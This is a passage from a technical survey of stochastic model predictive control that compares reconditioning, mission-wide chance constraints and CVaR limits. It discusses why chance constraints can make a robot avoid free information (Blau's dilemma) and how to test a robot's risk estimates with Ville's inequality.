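With the correct model, the two methods performed almost equally well. With the weak actuator, indirect feedback's unused risk fell from 12 percentage points to 0.2. Its constraints did not account for measurements showing that the vehicle was not responding as expected. Adding a penalty based on the latest measurement restored most of the margin at a lower cost than direct feedback and preserved the original guarantee.

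### Restarting only when it is possible

Like the rule that broke the limit in the table, direct feedback makes a new plan whenever it can and otherwise keeps the old one. *Recursively feasible stochastic predictive control using an interpolating initial state constraint* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2022) explains why several earlier safety proofs for such controllers don't hold.

Those proofs group the runs by the last time the controller restarted from a measurement. The plan made at that time met the limit, but the runs in the group may not. They are the runs in which every later attempt to restart failed, which usually means that the disturbances were bad. In the example with δ = 0.10, the old plan had a risk of 0.10 when the robot adopted it, but the risk is 0.18 among the runs where the robot is still following it after the news.

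Köhler and Zeilinger show that restarting is safe if the disturbances are independent, symmetric and most likely to be near zero, and the buffer is equally wide on both sides. Their controller can start a plan anywhere between the old prediction and the measurement, which shrinks the error towards zero. Under these conditions, shrinking the error can't make it more likely to leave the buffer.

The symmetric buffer matters even if the constraint is one-sided. In the paper's example, a quantity must stay above −2 with a probability of at least 81.4%, and the controller saves money by letting it drift down. A one-sided calculation gives a buffer of about 1.35, and a symmetric one gives 2.0. With the smaller buffer, indirect feedback met the requirement exactly, but the controllers that restarted fell short because they restarted after favourable disturbances, moving closer to the limit, and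 kept to the old plan after unfavourable ones.

With the larger buffer, restarting was safe and performed about as well on average as indirect feedback with the smaller buffer. The freedom to restart therefore did little more than offset the performance lost to the larger buffer.

In another simulation from the same paper, the timing of restarts had a large effect on cost. A controller that restarted whenever it could had a cost 53% higher than a simple fixed correction rule, while one that restarted only when this lowered its expected cost had a cost 18% lower than the fixed rule. Both controllers met the limit, so in this simulation using the latest measurement at every opportunity was safe but increased the cost.

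Schlüter and Allgöwer (2023), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Initial State and Variance Interpolation*, describe the problem similarly. A prediction covers every course the disturbances might take, but a measurement rules some of them out, and a larger share of those that remain may break the constraint. Their controller also starts between the measurement and the old prediction, but it adjusts the buffer too. It multiplies the variance carried over from the old prediction by ξ², where ξ is the weight given to that prediction, so a plan that starts close to the measurement needs a smaller buffer.

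This is the shrinking buffer from the boundary example, and it may have the same flaw. Schlüter and Allgöwer prove that the limit holds in the long run, but their proof treats the error as Gaussian throughout, even though the controller chooses ξ after the measurement and can pick a low value when the measurement is favorable and a high one when it is not. The buffers are also one-sided. Köhler and Zeilinger's objection therefore seems to apply, and a designer should check the guarantee by simulation before relying on it.

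### Limits on whole missions

The controllers discussed so far limit the risk at each step separately. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) instead limits the probability of any violation during a mission, which is usually what a designer cares about.

One way to keep a whole mission safe is to set a strict limit for each step. By Boole's inequality, a mission of N steps is safe with probability at least S if each step is safe with probability at least (N − 1 + S)/N. A 95% safe mission then requires 99.5% per step over ten steps and 99.95% over a hundred. This is often much stricter than necessary, because violations tend to happen together. In the extreme case of a robot that crosses the same strip every day, a violation on one day means a violation on every day.

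Wang and Gros instead track the probability that the rest of the mission will be safe. They prove that, at any step, the fraction of missions still safe multiplied by their average chance of staying safe equals the original probability. For example, if a mission has a 90% chance of staying safe throughout and 95% of missions are still safe halfway, those missions have an average chance of 0.90/0.95 = 94.7% of staying safe in the second half. Their chance is higher because they have already got through some of the risk. If a controller then took more risk and let that chance fall to 90%, the overall chance would fall to 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%.

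The replanning rule is a looser form of reconditioning. The new plan's chance of completing the mission safely must be at least γ times the old plan's, where γ is at most 1 and γ = 1 gives ordinary reconditioning. If the first plan is safe with probability S_0, the whole mission is safe with probability at least S_0 multiplied by all the γ factors. With γ below 1, the controller can take some of the unused risk each time it replans, but the designer fixes the total in advance.

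In the paper's example, a mission has 11 steps, S_0 is 0.98 and γ is 0.99 for each of ten replans, so the guaranteed probability of success is 0.98 × 0.99^10 = 88.63%. In 100,000 simulated missions, the success rate was 99.88%. The controller made each plan safe against thousands of randomly sampled disturbance sequences, which was far more cautious than the limit required. The missions were allowed a failure risk of about 11% but failed only about 0.1% of the time, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when replanning uses up the margin.

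### Reconditioning in a heating controller

Bartos, Didier and colleagues (2025) use a more demanding test in *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees*. Their controller optimises both its planned actions and its correction rule each time it replans. The first plan must meet the designer's limit. For every constraint and future step, each new plan must then be at least as likely to satisfy the constraint as the previous one, given the disturbances so far. They prove that this always leaves a permitted plan and that the original limit holds over all runs.

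With Gaussian disturbances, the rule means that if the old plan keeps the expected temperature two standard deviations above the minimum at some future step, the new plan must keep it at least two standard deviations above. The buffer in degrees can shrink if the new plan makes the temperature more predictable.

In the test, a simulated room had to stay above 21°C with a probability of at least 70% at every step, at the lowest possible heating cost. The table gives the results of 5,000 runs of ten steps each, with costs shown relative to a baseline.

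| Method | Lowest share of runs above 21°C at any step | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| First plan, never revised | 69.6% | −18.85 |
| Reconditioning | 69.4% | −18.86 |
| Reconditioning with a looser condition on the end of the plan | 69.7% | −19.65 |
| Earlier method with cautious bounds on disturbances | 91.2% | −18.72 |
| Indirect feedback with an optimised correction rule | 0.0% | −115.67 |

The standard error is about 0.65 percentage points, so the three figures just below 70% are within sampling error of the requirement. Reconditioning therefore used almost exactly the allowed risk and did not exceed it.

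The strict version gained almost nothing from replanning, because it required each new plan to end in the same way as the old one. In the looser version, replanning lowered the cost by 0.80, while raising the requirement from 70% to 80% increased it by 0.75. Replanning can therefore affect the cost about as much as a substantial change in the limit, even if the robot may never add risk after good news. However, the looser version checks only a finite number of future steps beyond the plan, so the proof doesn't fully cover it.

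The guarantee for indirect feedback depends heavily on fixing the correction rule in advance. When the controller could choose a new rule after each measurement, the error no longer had the distribution the designer had used to set the buffer. At one or more steps, the room was below 21°C in every run.

Bartos and colleagues also point out that if the old plan's next action is certain to violate a constraint, their rule lowers the required probability for that step to zero. Reconditioning then gives the controller no reason to avoid the violation, and it may take any action as far as that constraint is concerned. The original limit still holds because such cases are rare enough.

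### After a puncture

*Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene, 2025) criticises guarantees of this kind. A driver may have had good odds of finishing a journey without a flat tyre, but those odds are no use after a puncture. The paper argues that planning from a predicted state when the measured state is worse is like driving on as if the tyre were still sound.

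Their controller always plans from the measured state. If no plan from there meets the limits, it enlarges the permitted region by the smallest factor it can and adds a penalty for this to its objective function. The required probability then applies to the enlarged region. They prove that the enlargement needed is not expected to grow from one step to the next and that, under further conditions, it disappears in the long run.

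This is a more honest way to deal with the puncture, but it changes the guarantee. A designer who asked for a 95% chance of staying inside the original region gets a 95% chance of staying inside a region that may sometimes be larger, with no bound on how often the system leaves the original one. Enlarging the region makes more sense for a temperature limit, since a room can be slightly too cold, than for a strip of floor that is simply off limits. For a rule like that, a robot could relax only the required probability, by taking the lowest-risk plan when none meets the limit.

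A designer can combine the two approaches by reconditioning to protect the original limit and requiring the robot to reduce its risk after bad news whenever it can. The last of the five rules in the table does this. It doesn't fully answer the objection, since the robot may have only risky options left, but in that case no rule for choosing between plans could do better.

*Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (Schießl, Ou and colleagues, 2026) extends indirect feedback from chance constraints to limits on CVaR and similar measures. Adding a known amount to a cost adds the same amount to its CVaR, so the designer can use the CVaR of the error as the buffer. For a Gaussian error and α = 0.05, the buffer is 2.06σ, compared with 1.645σ for a 5% chance constraint.

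To prove this, suppose a quantity x must have a CVaR of at most p. The planned part of x is at most p minus the CVaR of the error, whatever disturbances have occurred. So x is at most that amount plus the error, and this sum has a CVaR of p. The proof does not use time consistency, because the controller never recomputes the CVaR of its constraint from a later state. As with other static limits, the conditional CVaR can still rise above p during a run.

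### From random disturbances to one unknown rule

None of these controllers had to learn its constraint, so their results apply only indirectly to a robot with a posterior over its constraint. The martingale accounting still applies in full, because it requires only that the robot update its probabilities correctly. The uncertainty can be about future weather or about a rule that was fixed long ago, and the robot's own movements can affect what it learns. Reconditioning therefore keeps the original limit for a robot that is still learning its constraint.

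As a counterpart to the fixed buffer of indirect feedback, the robot can choose, before it sets out, a set of candidate constraints that contains the true one with a probability of at least 1 − δ. It can then replan any number of times, as long as every plan is safe under every candidate in that set. It can violate the true constraint only if that constraint is outside the set, so the overall risk is at most δ. In the boundary example, the robot would never cross the original line, 1.65 m before the boundary's expected position.

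But this robot gains nothing from learning about its constraint, and it can behave absurdly after bad news. With δ = 0.05, the hospital robot could choose a set containing only the possibility that the strip is harmless, since that had a prior probability of 0.99. It could then cross the strip even after reading a notice that forbids crossing. Reconditioning has the same flaw if the old plan was to cross. The original guarantee still holds in both cases, so the comparison with the driver who has a puncture is fair.

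Köhler and Zeilinger's conditions for safe restarts generally don't carry over to beliefs about rules. They require independent and symmetric disturbances, but successive pieces of evidence about one rule all concern the same unknown fact. Beliefs about a rule can also shift very asymmetrically, as the hospital robot's do when it looks for tape.

Fiacchini and colleagues' result about fading relaxation does not apply here for a similar reason. A heating system can recover from a cold spell because its controller brings the temperature back and the next disturbance is as likely to help as to hurt. If a robot learns that a strip is probably off limits, nothing brings that probability back down. A risk of 0.18 after bad news may be acceptable as one outcome among many, but a robot that works under the same rule every day will face that news each time.

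Disturbances also differ from unknown rules in how soon a violation can be detected. A controller can usually measure whether the room is too cold, but a robot may cross a strip with a 4% chance of being off limits and learn a week later that it was. If the limit covers the probability of any violation during the mission, that probability is now 1 under every plan, so reconditioning would allow the robot to do anything for the rest of the mission. Limiting the expected number of violations works better. The same proof applies because that number is also an average, and after the discovery the robot may not plan more crossings of that strip than its old plan included.

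## What evidence about the constraint is worth, and what a wrong posterior does

The hospital robot could not avoid seeing the tape, but a robot can often choose whether to collect evidence, for instance by turning its camera, asking a porter or taking a route with a better view. Some ways of limiting its risk give it a reason not to collect that evidence.

### A robot that is better off not looking

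Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for crossing a strip and 4 for taking the detour. The strip has a 0.10 probability of being off limits, and the limit δ is also 0.10. The robot can look at the strip before it decides, without reducing its reward. Looking will change the probability to 0.02 or 0.18, with equal chance.

When the robot has to meet the limit at every belief, not looking leaves its risk at exactly 0.10, so it may cross and earn 10. If it looks, it crosses after good news but has to take the detour after bad news, so it earns 7 on average. It therefore prefers not to look, and would sacrifice up to 3 in reward to avoid looking, although looking would cut its violation rate from 10% to 1%.

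A robot bound only at the start can look and then cross regardless of what it sees, so it loses nothing by looking but makes no use of what it learns. For a robot with a fixed penalty of 50 per violation, crossing without looking scores 10 − 50 × 0.10 = 5. If it looks, crossing scores 9 after good news and 1 after bad news, so it crosses after good news and takes the detour, which scores 4, after bad news. The average is 6.5, so looking is worth 1.5.

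| Rule | Score without looking | Score with looking | Violation rate with looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit at every belief | 10 | 7 | 1% |
| Limit at the start only | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| Reconditioning | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| Reconditioning with a cap of 0.10 | 10 | 7 | 1% |
| Fixed price of 50 per violation | 5 | 6.5 | 1% |

The robot with a limit at every belief sometimes seeks evidence. If δ were 0.05, it would have to take the detour unless it looked, so looking would raise its earnings from 4 to 7. But once good news allowed it to cross, it would refuse a second look that might take the probability back above 0.05.

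An ordinary decision maker never has a reason to refuse free evidence. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) gives the standard argument. Each action's expected payoff is linear in the belief. The best payoff is the maximum of these lines, which is convex, so its average over the possible later beliefs is at least its value at the current belief. If violating the constraint carries a penalty of 50, the two lines are 10 − 50p and 4, where p is the probability that the strip is off limits. If a limit on p applies at every belief instead, the payoff is 10 up to p = 0.10 and 4 above it. This function isn't convex, so the argument doesn't apply, and the robot's initial belief is right at the drop.

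The argument also depends on the agent being able to ignore what it learns. Sulganik and Zilcha (1996), in *The Value of Information*, study agents whose permitted actions depend on the signal they receive, such as a manager who may not trade the firm's shares after getting inside information. They show that better information can hurt such an agent even if it widens the choice of actions after every signal.

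They also give a condition that prevents this. If a vague signal is a clear signal with noise added, every action available to the agent after the vague signal must also be available after each clear signal that could have produced it. Not looking is the vaguest signal, so the robot would have to be free to cross after either kind of news. Reconditioning meets this condition because the old plan always remains available. A limit imposed at every belief fails the condition whenever news can rule out the plan that the robot would have followed without the news.

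### Blau's dilemma

Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, found the same problem in chance-constrained programming, the search for the best plan under a chance constraint. His example led to the result

0 > EVSI > EVPI

where EVSI is the expected value of sample information, meaning imperfect evidence such as a test result, and EVPI is the expected value of perfect information. Both kinds of evidence made the decision maker worse off, and perfect information did more harm.

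The strip can produce the same ordering. Suppose a detector catches half of all off-limits strips and never gives a false alarm. It goes off 5% of the time, and the robot then has to take the detour. The robot therefore earns 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7 on average. A perfect detector goes off 10% of the time, and the robot earns 9.4. Without a detector it earns 10, so the imperfect detector is worth −0.3 and the perfect one −0.6. The perfect detector is worth less because it prevents more of the violations that the limit would have allowed.

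Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, complained that Blau had only sketched how his wider philosophical objections applied to chance constraints. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, compared chance-constrained programming with stochastic programming with recourse, which includes the cost of correcting a bad outcome, and called the former "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". They argued that two models can be mathematically equivalent without being economically equivalent.

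In the strip example, a penalty of 60 per violation makes crossing at least as good as the detour exactly when p is at most 0.10. A robot with this penalty can therefore act like one with a 10% limit at every belief. But looking is worth 2.4 under the penalty, compared with −3 under the limit. Looking reduces either robot's earnings by an average of 3. For the robot with the penalty, it also avoids nine violations per hundred journeys, which is worth 5.4 per journey, while the other robot gives no weight to violations within its limit.

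Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, took a Bayesian approach with a utility function under which information behaved normally. LaValle (1987) replied that maximising this utility was not equivalent to the original problem, so Jagannathan's approach did not refute Blau's example. In *Response*, Jagannathan gave a counterexample to a result LaValle had relied on. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, used a numerical example to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

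No ordinary expected utility can reproduce Blau's ordering, whoever was right about the disputed result, because free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility over a fixed set of actions. Replacing a limit with a utility function therefore changes the problem, even if the robot's choices at each belief stay the same. The change may be an improvement for a robot that can choose what to learn.

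### Whether foresight helps

A robot that plans around its own later choices still has the problem, because foresight leads it to avoid looking. A naive robot plans to cross whatever it sees, so it has no reason to avoid looking, but it then turns back after bad news. A robot with foresight predicts that it would turn back, so it keeps its camera off. The rover of Ho and colleagues would do the same if its reading were optional, since it may enter tunnel A without a reading but not after a bad one.

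Nested CVaR can have this effect even when no limit is imposed. Suppose the detour costs 6, a violation costs 25, crossing has a 10% chance of a violation, and α = 0.5. Without looking, crossing has a CVaR of 0.10 × 25/0.5 = 5, so the robot crosses. If it looks, crossing has a CVaR of 1 after good news and 9 after bad news, so after bad news it would take the detour at a cost of 6. Bad news makes up the worst half of outcomes, so looking has a nested CVaR of 6 and the robot prefers not to look. A perfect detector would lower this to 0.10 × 6/0.5 = 1.2, so only partial information does harm here.

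Li (2015) proves that a dynamically consistent decision maker is averse to partial information exactly when their preferences satisfy event complementarity, a property closely related to a dislike of unknown odds. An agent can therefore be dynamically consistent and still not want to learn.

Free evidence can't worsen the agent's score under entropic risk, a fixed penalty or static CVaR with a stored threshold, because in each case the agent minimises an average. The average is of exponentials for entropic risk, of costs plus penalties for the fixed penalty, and of the overshoot above the threshold for CVaR.

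A designer who wants to keep a limit at every belief can add a penalty for violations. In the strip example, looking reduces earnings by 3 and prevents 0.09 violations per journey, so any penalty above about 33 per violation makes looking worthwhile. The designer could also make looking compulsory, but this is hard to enforce because a robot with its camera always on can still choose a route from which it won't see the tape.

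### The argument over refusing information

Economists have had a similar debate about *ambiguity*, or uncertainty about the odds themselves. Suppose an urn contains 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. One bet pays 10 if the ball is red or yellow, and the other pays 10 if it is black or yellow. An agent that judges each bet by the worst possible proportions prefers the first, which has a two in three chance of winning. The second has only a one in three chance if there are no yellow balls.

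If the agent then learns that the ball isn't yellow, its preference reverses. The first bet now wins only if the ball is red, and there may be no red balls, while the second still has at least a one in three chance of winning. As in the biased coin example, the set of possible odds isn't rectangular. An agent that foresees the reversal would rather not find out whether the ball is yellow.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, list aversion to information among behaviours most economists would consider absurd or irrational. In an earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), they write that a statistician who chooses to ignore some of the available data should feel embarrassed. They accept that people may bind themselves against an opponent or a craving, for example by flushing their cigarettes, but argue that an agent's way of handling ambiguity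 is its own mental construct, which it can change if it dislikes the results.

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that the agent isn't averse to information itself. Staying ignorant lets it keep to its preferred bet, so it is weighing the value of information against the value of commitment. If the agent could commit to any plan, information would never hurt it, because it could commit to a plan that ignored the news. Siniscalchi also sees no principled reason to accept a smoker's wish to commit but not this agent's.

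Hill (2020) argues in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* that standard treatments apply dynamic consistency to the wrong decision tree, and that it should apply to the contingencies the agent expects. On this view, an agent that dislikes ambiguity refuses information only if accepting it would compromise other information the agent expected to receive, in which case the information wasn't free.

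Siniscalchi's explanation fits the strip well. The robot can't commit to crossing after bad news, so it would give up as much as 3 to avoid looking. But Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objection seems stronger for a robot than for a person, since a designer chose the rule and can replace it. Not looking also raises the violation rate from 1% to 10%, which affects other people.

Caution about the odds can also make information more valuable. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, considers two actions that each pay 1 in one state and −1 in the other. If the agent knows nothing about the odds and judges by the worst case, either action scores −1. With perfect information it is sure of getting 1, so the information is worth 2. To an agent with any single set of odds, it would be worth at most 1. (The difference disappears if the cautious agent can toss a coin between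 the actions, which guarantees it an average of 0.)

### When the odds are wrong

A robot can meet every limit under its own posterior and still break the rules too often if that posterior is wrong. The posterior depends on a prior and on assumptions about how people behave. Chou and colleagues, for example, assume that a demonstration is equally likely under every constraint that could explain it. Suppose porters always avoid strips that are off limits but also happen to avoid half of the harmless ones. Seeing them avoid a strip should then raise the probability that it is off limits from 10% to about 18%. Under the equal-likelihood assumption, it stays at 10%.

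Suppose that 20% of strips are off limits, twice the robot's prior of 10%, but that looking is as reliable as the robot thinks. A robot that crosses without looking breaks the rule on 20% of journeys, twice its limit, and so does a robot bound only at the start that looks and crosses anyway. A robot that crosses only after good news breaks the rule on 2% of journeys. Each of its crossings has a 4.4% chance of breaking the rule, which is more than the 2% it believes but still well within the limit.

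Evidence can therefore protect against a wrong prior if the robot collects it and acts on it. The robot that had to meet a limit at every belief would have been safe if it had looked, but that rule gave it a reason not to look.

If the robot's way of responding to evidence is fixed, doubling the prior probability that a strip is off limits can at most double the overall violation rate. Reconditioning would then keep the rate within 2δ instead of δ. The error can be larger after particular evidence. In this example, the true risk after good news is about 2.2 times what the robot believes.

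### Why the chosen plan is likely to be riskier than it looks

Comparing many plans can make a robot more likely to be misled by an estimation error. Suppose ten plans each have a true risk of 0.10, and the robot's estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, independently of the others. The estimates are right on average. But if the limit is 0.05, the robot has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one plan that appears to meet it, even though every plan's true risk is twice the limit. If it considered only one plan, the chance would be 50%.

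A correct posterior would avoid this problem because it would account for the chance that a low estimate was just luck. Here it would put the risk of every plan at 0.10. The problem arises when the robot treats an estimate with errors as the true risk. Replanning can make it worse, since each new search gives the robot another chance to pick a plan whose risk it has underestimated.

Sampling can introduce such errors even if the posterior is right. When Chou and colleagues' planner tests its plans against a finite sample of constraints, it may choose a plan that happens to avoid the obstacles in that sample. A designer can correct for this by testing the finished plan against a fresh sample. But if the posterior is wrong, a fresh sample from it will have the same errors.

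### How well calibrated inferred rules are

A posterior is *calibrated* if events it gives a 10% probability happen 10% of the time. The closest recent evidence is about inferred rewards, which are relevant because a constraint can act like a large negative reward.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses methods that infer a reward function from demonstrations. Sampling from the exact posterior becomes impractical with many unknowns, so later methods approximate it. One of these uses a single estimate of each action's long-run value, which leaves out uncertainty about which policy is best and makes its posterior much narrower than the true one. The paper's own method keeps a distribution over those values.

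A posterior that is too narrow can greatly increase the risk. In the earlier boundary example, a standard deviation of 1 m required a buffer of 1.65 m. If the robot's posterior wrongly had a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the buffer would be only 0.82 m, and the actual chance of crossing the boundary would be about 21% instead of 5%.

Learning from human feedback can cause similar problems. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) considers reward models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual training method gives one score per answer, with no measure of uncertainty. It also turns a 51% preference and a 99% preference into the same label, which harms calibration. A planner that lowers uncertain rewards for safety will gain little if the uncertainty estimates are poor.

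The paper suggests measuring uncertainty by training several models and comparing their predictions, or by using a Bayesian final layer. It also recommends training with the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, which preserves how confident the people were. These changes should help with noisy feedback, but they can't reveal a rule that no demonstration or answer provided evidence about.

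### Rare costs that the model leaves out

A model can be almost entirely right and still omit something very costly. Shapiro and Li study what happens when one mixes a small amount of something else into a probability distribution. Let ε be the share of the new distribution in which the cost is some large number κ. For CVaR and many related measures,

new risk ≥ (1 − ε) × old risk + εκ

A large enough κ can raise the risk by any amount, no matter how small ε is. *Value at risk*, the lowest cost that the agent exceeds with probability at most α, is much less sensitive when ε is smaller than α.

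In the tape example, suppose the model for plan X omitted a one-in-a-thousand chance of a cost of 10,000. With α = 0.1, including it raises X's CVaR from 5.6 to about 106. A missing cost of only 145 would be enough to make X's CVaR worse than Y's. X's value at risk rises from 0 to 4, and would rise no further if the missing cost were a million.

The mean isn't robust either, but it changes by only about a tenth as much as CVaR does here. Entropic risk can be even more sensitive than CVaR. With λ = 0.1, including the missing cost of 145 raises X's score from 1.03 to about 76.

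Shapiro and Li note that some authors see CVaR's sensitivity as an advantage, because it takes large losses into account. A more robust measure that ignores how bad the worst outcomes are has a serious drawback as a safety limit. A designer can instead cap the loss from any outcome at M. The mixture then changes CVaR by at most εM/α, which is 0.2 in this example if M = 20. The cap makes the score more stable, but the robot then treats all outcomes worse than M as equally bad.

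Adding a share ε of some other distribution changes the probability of violating a chance constraint by at most ε, but even a small change can greatly reduce the payoff. If the robot's risk is already exactly 0.10, any increase rules out crossing and cuts its payoff from 10 to 4. Dupačová and Branda (2012) study the robustness of programs with probabilistic constraints. They note that the set of permitted plans depends on the distribution, which prevents them from using the simplest bounds on how much the best achievable value can change.

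### Checking the robot's risk estimates

A designer can test a posterior without waiting to find out which rules the robot has broken. If the posterior is right, the risk of a fixed plan is a martingale, so new evidence doesn't change it on average. *Ville's inequality*, named after the mathematician Jean Ville, then limits how often the risk can rise to a high level:

P(risk ever reaches c) ≤ starting risk / c

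A risk that starts at 0.05 should therefore reach 0.5 in at most 10% of episodes. To see why, suppose the designer records the risk when it first reaches 0.5, or at the end of the episode if it never does. The recorded risks must average 0.05. If more than 10% of them were at least 0.5, those alone would bring the average above 0.05.

The robots' logs contain everything needed for this test. If the risk reached 0.5 in 200 of 1,000 independent episodes, the posterior is almost certainly wrong. The inequality also applies to reconditioning, under which the risk never rises on average. For other kinds of replanning, the designer can record the old plan's risk just before and after each piece of evidence and check whether the changes average zero, as they should.

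Checking the bound at more than one risk level can reveal an error that a single level would miss. Suppose the robot starts with a risk of 0.05, the true rate is 0.10, and the robot always learns the truth by the end of the episode. In 10% of episodes, its risk reaches 1. This is consistent with the bound of 10% for reaching 0.5, but it is twice the bound of 5% for reaching 1.

However, a robot that never looks can pass the test with any prior, because its risk stays at 0.05. The test also needs episodes with separate rules, because repeated trips across one strip count as a single case.

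When the robots do find out which strips were off limits, the designer can use a more powerful test. Suppose the robots believe that 10% of strips are off limits and the designer suspects 20%. The designer starts with a score of 1, doubles it for each crossing that turns out to be off limits, and multiplies it by 8/9 for each harmless one. If the robots are right, the score stays the same on average, since 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the designer checks it. If the true rate is 20%, the score typically reaches 20 after about 70 crossings. By then the robots have broken the rule about 14 times instead of the 7 they expected.
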